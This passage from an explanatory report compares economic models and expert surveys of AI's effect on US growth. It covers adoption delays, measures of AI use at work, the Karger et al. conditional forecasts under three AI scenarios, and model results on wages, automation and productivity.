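Legal delays are the hardest to model, and none of the main models has a separate equation for them. AI Frontiers lists medical device approval, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards as sources of delay in health care. A modeller could represent such rules with a lower ceiling on adoption, a slower adoption curve, or a date before which only people can do certain tasks. A curve based on earlier software already includes the average effect of past rules, but modellers can't use it to estimate what would happen if legislators changed them.

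Kent Applied reports that 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses in the Census survey used AI in early October 2026, 3 points more than businesses overall. But the survey counts a clinic as using AI even if it does so only to write letters, while the strictest rules apply to diagnosis and treatment. An index based on firms' AI purchases ranks health care behind information, finance, manufacturing and retail.

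Safety rules also exist for a reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention, largely because developers cannot anticipate every situation a complex model will encounter.

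Most models include only some of these delays.

| Model | Adoption by firms | Building capital | Laws and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | fixed share of profitable tasks, without a curve | extra investment raises GDP, but no building time | no separate delay |
| Arnon | S-shaped curve based on earlier software | no separate delay | only as part of the curve |
| Jones and Tonetti | firms switch once machines are cheaper | limited by saving, with no extra cost for speed | none |
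| *GATE* | immediate | costs rise with speed | none |
| *AI 2027* | almost immediate | described in the story, not calculated | mostly waived in the story |
| Korinek and colleagues | S-shaped curve | responds partly to higher returns | only as part of the curve |

Forecasts differ partly because modellers chose to include different factors. The models with the fastest growth tend to leave out adoption, while those with the slowest growth tend to leave out rapid improvement in AI.

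### How much work people do with AI

Measures of AI use give very different figures because they count different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 executives in four countries about whether their firms use AI. The Ramp AI Index, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), uses corporate spending data to count firms that pay for AI. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the previous two weeks.

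Other surveys ask workers. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) report Gallup's results. The GenAI Adoption Tracker also asks how many hours people spend using AI (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

| What the survey counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
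| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses in the Ramp index that pay for AI | more than half | St. Louis Fed |
| US businesses that used AI in the previous two weeks | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Nordqvist |
| US employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
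| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Kemp |
| US work hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
| US work hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | Nordqvist |

The latest Census figure is not strictly comparable with earlier ones because an executive order led the Census Bureau to change the survey's wording. Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

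The share of firms that use AI overstates the share of work done with it because a firm counts in full even if one team uses AI for one task. This is partly offset because large firms are more likely to use AI. In late 2025, the 18 percent of US firms that used it employed 32 percent of workers, according to Korinek and colleagues. If workers who use AI work average hours, the tracker's figures imply that they spend about 14 percent of their working time with it (6.3 ÷ 45.2). Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

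Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that AI is used for only 10 percent of the work it could affect. Since they put that work at 14 percent of the total, AI would be involved in 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. The tracker's 6.3 percent of hours is more than four times as high. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a worker may use AI for only part of an hour that counts towards the 6.3 percent. Even so, the gap is large enough that their starting point may be too low.

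If workers turned all the time AI saved them into extra output, labour productivity would be about 2 percent higher. But nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

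An employee who finishes a report twenty minutes early may use the time to check it again or take a break. The firm gains more if it changes who writes reports or reorganizes so that it no longer needs them. Frequent AI users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate.

### The case for slow diffusion

Someone can think AI is powerful and still expect it to spread slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI has effects more than the pace of AI progress will. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, but they also oppose treating today's institutions as fixed.

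Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as their main example. AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They see the next step as asking whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. The delay is therefore partly a policy choice, which makes it hard to forecast from past data.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If most of a firm's work is open-ended, high test scores may exaggerate how much of it the firm can hand over to AI.

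Past forecasts offer some support. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology were remarkably accurate, but most of his predictions about its social effects were not. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that the two are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

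The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a major technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For a year, five of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The next year the five return to production and the firm makes 110 units with the new methods, so measured productivity rises by 16 percent. Official statistics understate productivity in the first year because they do not count the redesign as an investment, and they overstate productivity growth in the second.

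Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity was about 16 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they counted the unmeasured investments that went with computer hardware and software.

The J-curve makes today's small effects weaker evidence against large gains later, but it is not evidence that such gains will come. National accounts count most of the trillion dollars of AI investment, because it goes into buildings and chips. The uncounted investment behind the J-curve is the time that firms' own staff spend on retraining and redesign, which none of these surveys measures. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues don't expect a sharp rebound. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

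Companies may also delay some reorganisation until a recession. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that they have historically saved automation-related layoffs for downturns (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do the same with AI, its effects could arrive in bursts rather than smoothly.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike electric motors, AI agents might be able to help reorganise the workplaces that adopt them. They could map how a firm works, connect its software, train its staff and write the documents that regulators require. AI Frontiers cites automated compliance as one reason AI could spread faster than electricity or steam. The best evidence for this argument is the sharp rise in AI's share of research and development work at Anthropic during 2026, which shows that work can change very quickly in some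 firms. But Anthropic builds the AI, employs experts in using it and does much of its work in software, so most other firms will probably take longer.

Because AI is software, a firm that has connected a model to its systems can often replace it with a better one in days, whereas a factory had to buy new motors. Firms can also change suppliers quickly. In the Ramp data, Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026, and by October more firms paid for its products than for those of any other provider tracked, according to the St. Louis Fed. An S-curve for first use misses later improvements in AI, which reach existing users almost at once. Modellers can account for them by letting the gain per task grow over time, as Korinek and colleagues do in their faster scenarios.

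New firms could avoid reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start. If such firms began with 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would hold half of it in less than six years. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use at younger firms, which fits this argument. In the Census data that Willison charts, 23.3 percent of businesses with one to four employees use AI, compared with 21 to 22 percent of those with five to nineteen. Both patterns are weak evidence, since many very small businesses are old and a firm can use AI without being built around it. New firms would still need customers, licences and, in many industries, buildings and equipment.

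The ratio of businesses that use AI to those that do not has grown at about the same rate since 2023, even though AI agents improved enormously over that time. If AI were already speeding up its own adoption, that rate should be rising each year. Lichtenberg reports that businesses' use of AI is 2.3 points above what they had predicted six months earlier. That gap is small compared with the acceleration that a fast transition would require.

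The steady rate is good evidence that agents have not yet removed the obstacles to a firm's first use of AI, but much weaker evidence about how deeply existing users rely on it. A firm that uses AI to write emails one year and to run its accounts the next counts as one user in both years. The share of work hours that involve AI and the share of tasks that firms hand over completely would show such a change much sooner than the number of firms using AI.

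## Forecasts from economists and AI experts under shared scenarios

A growth forecast combines a belief about what AI will be able to do with a belief about how the economy will respond. Someone who predicts 2.5 percent growth may think that AI progress will stall, or that firms will be slow to adopt highly capable AI. **Conditional forecasting** separates the two beliefs. Researchers give all forecasters the same description of future AI and ask how the economy would respond if it came true.

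Karger and colleagues used this method with 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants took eight hours on average to complete it. They gave an unconditional forecast for each economic quantity, then forecast it under each of three scenarios, and said how likely they thought each scenario was.

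### The three scenarios

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. AI is "a capable assisting technology" in the slow scenario and an "effective collaborator" in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it can surpass "the best human minds and workers".

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come from people | automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid advances, for example in solar cells | does years of research in days, weeks or months; finds cancer cures |
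| Software | does about half of one-day freelance jobs | does almost all jobs of up to five days | outperforms every human freelancer |
| Business | resolves most customer complaints | runs projects lasting several days | manages a company like a highly competent CEO |
| Writing | respectable short stories | publishable novels | prize-winning novels |
| Robots and cars | load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | do so in any US home as fast as a person; robotaxis go anywhere people can drive | do chores and plumbing repairs in any home in the world, and all factory work |

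An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than that professional's 2025 salary. The scenarios don't specify how many firms use the AI, and forecasters were warned that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use.

Participants imagined a panel of experts choosing the best-fitting scenario at the end of 2030. They then gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice.

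| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups' forecasts are similar, but individual forecasts vary widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more.

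### Higher growth, but no explosion

The next table shows each group's median forecasts. The first number in each cell is the unconditional forecast, and the second is the forecast under the rapid scenario.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5 / 3.3% | 2.5 / 3.7% | 2.5 / 3.7% | 2.4 / 3.5% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | 2.5 / 3.5% | 3.0 / 5.3% | 2.5 / 4.0% | 2.8 / 4.5% |
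| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0 / 59.3% | 61.1 / 60.0% | 62.0 / 59.0% | 62.0 / 60.6% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3 / 55.0% | 60.0 / 54.0% | 58.2 / 54.6% | 60.0 / 57.7% |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2030 | 73.2 / 75.0% | 72.9 / 75.0% | 72.1 / 74.4% | 72.0 / 75.0% |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2050 | 75.0 / 80.0% | 75.0 / 80.0% | 74.5 / 75.0% | 75.0 / 80.0% |

For comparison, US growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in 2020–24, and the richest tenth of households owned 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023. Labour force participation, the share of civilians aged 16 and over who work or look for work, was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

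Economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario are high but have precedents. US growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last owned 80 percent of wealth in 1939. With rapid progress, economists expect the economy to be 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise forecast, but median household income to be only 7 percent higher ($100,000 instead of $93,175). They expect workers' share of business income to fall from 55 percent to 45 percent, while AI experts expect it to fall to 40 percent.

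Economists were also much less sure about this scenario. The median economist's 80 percent range was 1 to 7 percent a year for growth in 2045–49 and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation in 2050.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Economists forecast labour force participation of 59.2 percent in the slow scenario and 55.0 percent in the rapid one. The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to 270 million people, is about 11 million, which Karger and colleagues round down. The estimate depends heavily on how they weighted the responses. They gave extra weight to experienced and non-European economists because too few of them had answered. Without the weights, the rapid forecast for 2050 is 58.0 percent instead of 55.0. Some people might also leave the labour force by choice because they have become richer.

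### Is the dispute about timelines?

A simple calculation suggests that timelines matter little to these forecasters. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches the unconditional forecast. If economists became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by only 0.8 points.

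Forecasters disagree far more about the effects of a given scenario. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 3.1 percent or less in 2045–49, and another quarter forecast 10 percent or more.

To compare the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In an invented example, two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress. Ann thinks rapid progress has a 30 percent chance and would bring 6 percent growth. Ben gives it a 10 percent chance and thinks it would leave growth at 2 percent. Both are uncertain about their growth forecasts, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

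- **Disagreement about timelines.** Ann counts three times as much as Ben in the rapid scenario, because she thinks it is three times as likely. The average forecast there is therefore 5 percent, 3 points higher than without rapid progress. Ann's and Ben's probabilities are each 10 points away from their average of 20 percent, which changes expected growth by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. The square of this is 0.09.
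- **Disagreement about effects.** In the rapid scenario, Ann is 1 point above the average forecast and Ben is 3 points below it. The variance is ¾ × 1² + ¼ × 3² = 3. The scenario has a 20 percent chance, so it adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.
- **Each person's own uncertainty.** Not knowing how much growth a scenario would bring adds 1² = 1. Not knowing which scenario will happen adds 1.35, which is the average of 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.1 × 0.9, multiplied by 3².

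| Source of variance | Ann and Ben | Economists, growth in 2025–29 | Economists, growth in 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth in a scenario | 33% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a scenario | 20% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 44% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Among the economists, disagreement about AI's economic effects contributes about 50 times as much variance to forecasts as disagreement about AI timelines. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025. After comparing published forecasts, he found that people disagree about AI, not about economics.

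In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the main survey with academic economists, gave a shorter version to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29. This suggests that shorter timelines alone add little to economists' growth forecasts, although the two surveys had different respondents and so do not show how anyone's forecast changed.

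The 50-to-1 ratio still exaggerates the difference. Karger and colleagues merge the slow and moderate scenarios in this calculation because they asked for ranges only in the unconditional and rapid cases. The calculation therefore treats disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about its effects. A rough correction, based on how widely the probabilities and growth forecasts vary, lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1.

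The result also depends on most participants expecting rapid progress to have modest effects. If rapid progress added 30 points to growth in the example instead of 3, Ann and Ben's disagreement about timelines would contribute 9 to the variance instead of 0.09. Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10 percent when they pool the forecasts, to keep outliers from dominating the variance. The cap is sensible for most of the sample, but it shrinks the forecasts of explosive growth that much of the public debate is about.

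The survey is therefore good evidence that faster AI progress alone would not settle the disagreement among economists. It is weaker evidence about why economists disagree with people who expect explosive growth, because few of those people took part.

### What happens after 2030?

The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, but the forecasts extend to 2050. Two forecasters can agree on what AI will do in 2030 and still imagine very different AI in 2045, and the variance calculation counts that difference as disagreement about economics.

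Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, makes this criticism in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). McCluskey expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid. On the second panel, McCluskey gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large after twenty years, compared with twice as large at 3.5 percent.

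McCluskey's higher probability of rapid progress explains almost none of this gap. Applying McCluskey's scenario probabilities to the other superforecasters' growth forecasts for 2045–49 raises their expected growth only to about 3.3 percent. The rest of the gap comes from beliefs about AI after 2030 or about how the economy would respond. The survey cannot separate these two explanations, but it could if the scenarios also described AI in 2040.

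Even that might not separate capability from diffusion. McCluskey argues that the usual models of adoption lose relevance once AI can create companies mostly run by AI. How quickly AI spreads would then depend on what it can do. The distinction works better for 2030, when most firms will still have human managers and existing ways of working.

One economist in the survey reasoned that growth would fall again once industries had fully adopted AI. McCluskey replies in Bayesian Investor that human-level AI would have the same effect as rapid population growth, so the economy could keep expanding after adoption. This is again a disagreement about whether AI raises the level of output or its growth rate. The economist's reasoning fits AI that makes existing work cheaper, while McCluskey's fits AI that can do nearly all work, as in the robot economy described earlier.

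### Does the rapid scenario mean full automation?

The rapid scenario does not reach full automation, since people still set the "high-level vision". The forecasts therefore do not contradict Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth.

But weak links alone would not keep growth as low as economists expect. With 3.5 percent growth, the economy would be about 2.4 times as large after 25 years. Under the weak-links formula, even with σ at 0.3, it could become 2.7 times as large if people kept half of today's tasks, and 27 times as large if they kept a tenth. Economists who forecast 3.5 percent must therefore expect people to keep much more of the work than the scenario suggests, or expect other obstacles.

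In their written reasons, they mostly cite other obstacles, most often slow and uneven adoption, and compare AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. Others point to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects workers to use generative AI in only 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

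Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect low growth in 2030, but a weaker one for 2045–49, when firms would have had at least fifteen years to adopt AI that can run a company. Moll and Imas argue against double-digit growth only for the next 10 to 15 years.

Karger and colleagues also looked at the fifth of participants with the highest unconditional growth forecasts for 2030. Many of them expect scientific breakthroughs to outweigh the obstacles. Some doubt that GDP would still be a useful measure in such a changed world, partly because it is unclear whether US GDP would include production in space.

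### Did they reason from a model?

Participants had to explain their forecasts but did not have to use a model. Their explanations rely heavily on historical growth rates and earlier technologies. The survey also showed past data prominently on the page where participants entered their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues concede that this may have anchored participants to history.

Some of the economists' forecasts are hard to explain with a task-based model. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms paralegals, bookkeepers and software engineers. Yet economists expect information, finance and business services to employ 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, about the same as today. They expect the share in manufacturing, construction and mining to fall from 13 to 8 percent. These forecasts could make sense if robots improved quickly and the remaining office tasks became more valuable, but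 they don't show why economists expect these outcomes.

Economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth. Their ranking changed little when they assumed rapid AI progress, and it had no visible relationship with how exposed each occupation is to AI. The rankings cover only the period to 2030 and come from a small sample, so they are weak evidence on their own.

The most extreme outcomes seem to have been especially hard to quantify. One economist entered 20 percent growth for a "material utopia" and said such numbers become somewhat meaningless. McCluskey objects that factories can often expand by much more than 20 percent a year, so growth limited mainly by robot production could be faster.

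Forecasts based on history can be at least as good as forecasts from a model. Growth in US GDP per person has stayed near 2 percent a year through electrification and computerisation, and a model can precisely describe a mechanism that turns out not to matter. But machines have never been able to do most human work, so history is a poor guide to this scenario.

### Who took part

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom only 121 are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. The weights correct for experience and continent, but they cannot correct for participants being unusually interested or uninterested in AI.

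McCluskey expected AI experts to forecast growth five to ten times as high as they did. Their forecasts may have been lower because the employees who saw AI having the least effect had the most time for an eight-hour survey. The invitation lists had more than 2,200 names before Karger and colleagues removed duplicates, and only 30 industry professionals completed the survey.

The second panel, which included 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists, partly tests this criticism. Their median forecasts for 2045–49 under rapid progress were 6.0 and 5.5 percent, close to the 5.3 percent in the main survey, so the small sample is probably not the main reason for the low median. But participants in both surveys chose whether to join, and only about a quarter of the panel's original industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Karger and colleagues acknowledge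 that their sample may leave out the most extreme beliefs about AI progress.

### The scenarios compared with AI in late 2026

AI has already passed parts of the slow scenario, four years early. In August 2025, shortly before the survey began, the longest METR time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 30 hours by December 2026. In the slow scenario, AI does about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, but AI's programming ability is probably now between the slow and moderate scenarios.

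In research, AI has also moved beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Moll and Imas point to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. People still do most of the driving today, while in the moderate scenario robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

The participants finished before most of this progress, and the second panel's higher probabilities suggest that experts were already revising their views by February 2026. However, the Forecasting Research Institute later found that roughly four in five people in each group thought life in late 2030 would closely resemble life in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That description is too vague to match to any of the three scenarios.

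The uneven progress is a problem for the survey because each scenario combines cognitive and physical abilities. Karger and colleagues say that participants who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Some forecasts for the rapid scenario may therefore describe an economy with highly capable software but mediocre robots. Asking about software and robots separately would show how much economists' modest growth forecasts reflect doubts about automating physical work.

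## Running one economic model under several AI paths

Karger and colleagues gave every forecaster the same description of AI and let each judge the economic effects. Modellers can instead run one model of the economy several times, changing only the assumed AI path. Differences between the runs then come entirely from that assumption.

### When human work stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal. Machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, and this limit rises exponentially as computing improves. The scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks lie at each level of complexity, as Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

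In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, so some work always remains for people. Machines take over 1 percent of that work each year, compared with the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business. Output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. In the two scenarios with full automation, complexity has an upper limit because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Machines reach this limit after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in the other. Output then grows by 18 percent a year, but wages collapse before machines have taken over the last task. In the 5-year scenario, wages collapse after about 3 years.

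Wages can collapse even while people still have tasks that machines cannot do. The model economy starts with 4.6 machines per worker, and a machine does as much of a task as a worker does. Suppose there are 46 machines, 10 workers and 56 equally important tasks. At first, machines can do 34 of the tasks. The 10 workers have to cover the other 22, so an hour of their time is worth much more than an hour of machine time. Once machines can do 46 tasks, there is one machine or one worker for each task, and an hour of either is worth the same. With the paper's settings, the wage is then 64 percent below its starting level. The two values become equal at this same point for any σ above zero, so weak links do not protect wages from it.

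Investment can delay the collapse, because more machines make workers scarce again. The result is a race between automation and investment. Let x be the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and G the growth rate of a fully automated economy, here 18 percent. In the long run:

wage growth = x ÷ (1−σ), if x is at most (1−σ) × G

wage growth = (G − x) ÷ σ, if x is between (1−σ) × G and G

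If x is above G, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. With σ at 0.5, this gives:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% (business as usual) | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | wages collapse |

Up to 9 percent, faster automation helps workers because the economy builds machines quickly enough to keep people scarce. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. (The March 2024 draft has the share rising to one, which contradicts its own growth rates.)

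If task complexity has an upper limit, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year (x) must eventually exceed 18 percent, and no amount of saving can prevent the collapse. For example, if machines take over the same number of tasks every year until none are left, they take a tenth of the remaining tasks in a year with ten years to go, and a fifth with five years to go.

The 18 percent figure depends on the generous assumption that each unit of capital produces half its value in a year. Subtracting 10 percent for wear and the 4 percent that savers require for waiting leaves 36 percent, and growth in the model is half of that. If capital produced only 30 percent of its value a year, growth after full automation would be 8 percent.

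The wage results also change when Korinek and Suh add other features to the model:

- **A burst of automation.** If AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and then begin to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up.
- **Scarce resources.** If minerals or other fixed resources earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. After 25 years, people earn no more than machines.
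- **Automated research.** If machines also do enough of the research, their productivity rises without limit, and wages rise with it.

The last two features push wages in opposite directions, and the paper does not model them together. The collapse result therefore assumes an economy where AI takes over production but does not speed up invention.

### AI as a tool and as an agent

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme paths for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human researchers, each of whom becomes 10 to 90 percent more productive. In "Agent World", AI also does research and produces goods by itself:

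output = capital^0.35 × [technology × (people + ω × AI agents)]^0.65

Here ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing equipment, and people and agents improve technology by doing research.

Many of the settings are unknown, so Sytsma runs the model 1,000 times with randomly chosen values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws ω from a range of 1 to 10 and spending on computing equipment from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. The number of agents that a unit of equipment can support varies by a factor of 1,000.

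| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The report's main result is that Agent World grows a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. The median difference is 2.6 points. Compared with an economy without AI, Agent World grows 4.0 points faster.

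A few runs with enormous growth raise the averages. Mean GDP in Agent World is about 3.6 times that of Tool World by 2045, but an economy growing at the median rate would be only about 1.7 times as large. The number of agents per unit of equipment affects the results most, and Sytsma says there is no direct evidence for it. The 3.8 points are therefore a summary of the chosen ranges, not a forecast. The model also assumes that agents are safe and are perfect substitutes for people, and that firms use them without delay. It has no weak links, so its results are closer to an upper estimate of what agents could add.

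Sytsma also calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times US GDP in 2025, depending on how much people dislike risk, to make up for its lower output until 2045. Jones roughly estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth slightly more than a year's GDP per person. By that standard, Tool World would be the better choice if it avoided a 1 to 3 percent risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

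### Five inputs that describe an AI path

The most detailed comparison comes from Korinek and colleagues, whose model the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and has an interest in how people see AI's effects, though the paper says its views are not necessarily the company's. The paper's estimate of how much work AI affects today also comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model, Claude.

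The model describes AI's role in production with five inputs:

- **Affected tasks** are the share of all human work, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with.
- **Diffusion** is how often people use AI for those tasks. If AI can review contracts and diffusion is 40 percent, firms use it for 40 of every 100 contracts.
- **The gain per task** is the natural logarithm of the increase in productivity. A gain of 0.45 means 57 percent more output from the same resources, or a 36 percent lower cost.
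- **The automation share** is the part of AI use in which AI does the task alone instead of helping a worker.
- **New tasks** are the tasks AI creates for people, as a fraction of those it automates.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
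| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of all work done with AI (affected tasks × diffusion) | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The first three inputs determine productivity. For small gains, Hulten's theorem gives the rise in TFP as workers' share of income multiplied by all three. For the substantial path:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This shortcut gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent, compared with an exact solution of 0.029. On the extreme path, it gives 0.144, compared with an exact solution of 0.122.

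The product of affected tasks, diffusion and the gain per task is 20 times as large on the extreme path as on the modest one. Affected tasks contribute a factor of 2.5, diffusion a factor of 3 and the gain per task a factor of 2.7. Beliefs about which tasks AI can do therefore account for only about a third of the difference. This helps explain why Karger and colleagues, whose scenarios left diffusion open, found so much disagreement even when they held AI's capabilities constant.

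### Results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
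| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Cognitive jobs here are those in management, the professions, sales and offices, which employ 62 percent of US workers.

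Korinek and colleagues compare the modest path with Acemoglu's and the OECD's forecasts, and the substantial path with those of banks and consultants. One set of equations can therefore produce much of the range in published forecasts. The original forecasters may not accept these equations, though, especially those who expect AI research to cause explosive growth.

The growth rates in the table cover only the last year, when AI's effects are strongest. From 2024 to 2030, growth on the substantial path averages about 3.4 percent a year. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast almost the same rate, 3.3 percent, for 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI outperforms the best human workers by the end of 2030, whereas on the substantial path it does only 12 percent of all work. Under this model, the economists' forecast would imply that firms leave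 most of AI's abilities unused.

### Why GDP rises more than TFP

On the substantial path, GDP rises by 8.3 percent but TFP by only 3.1 percent. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. Capital rises by 13.8 percent and earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the increase raises output by about 5.4 percent. Higher unemployment lowers output by about half a percent.

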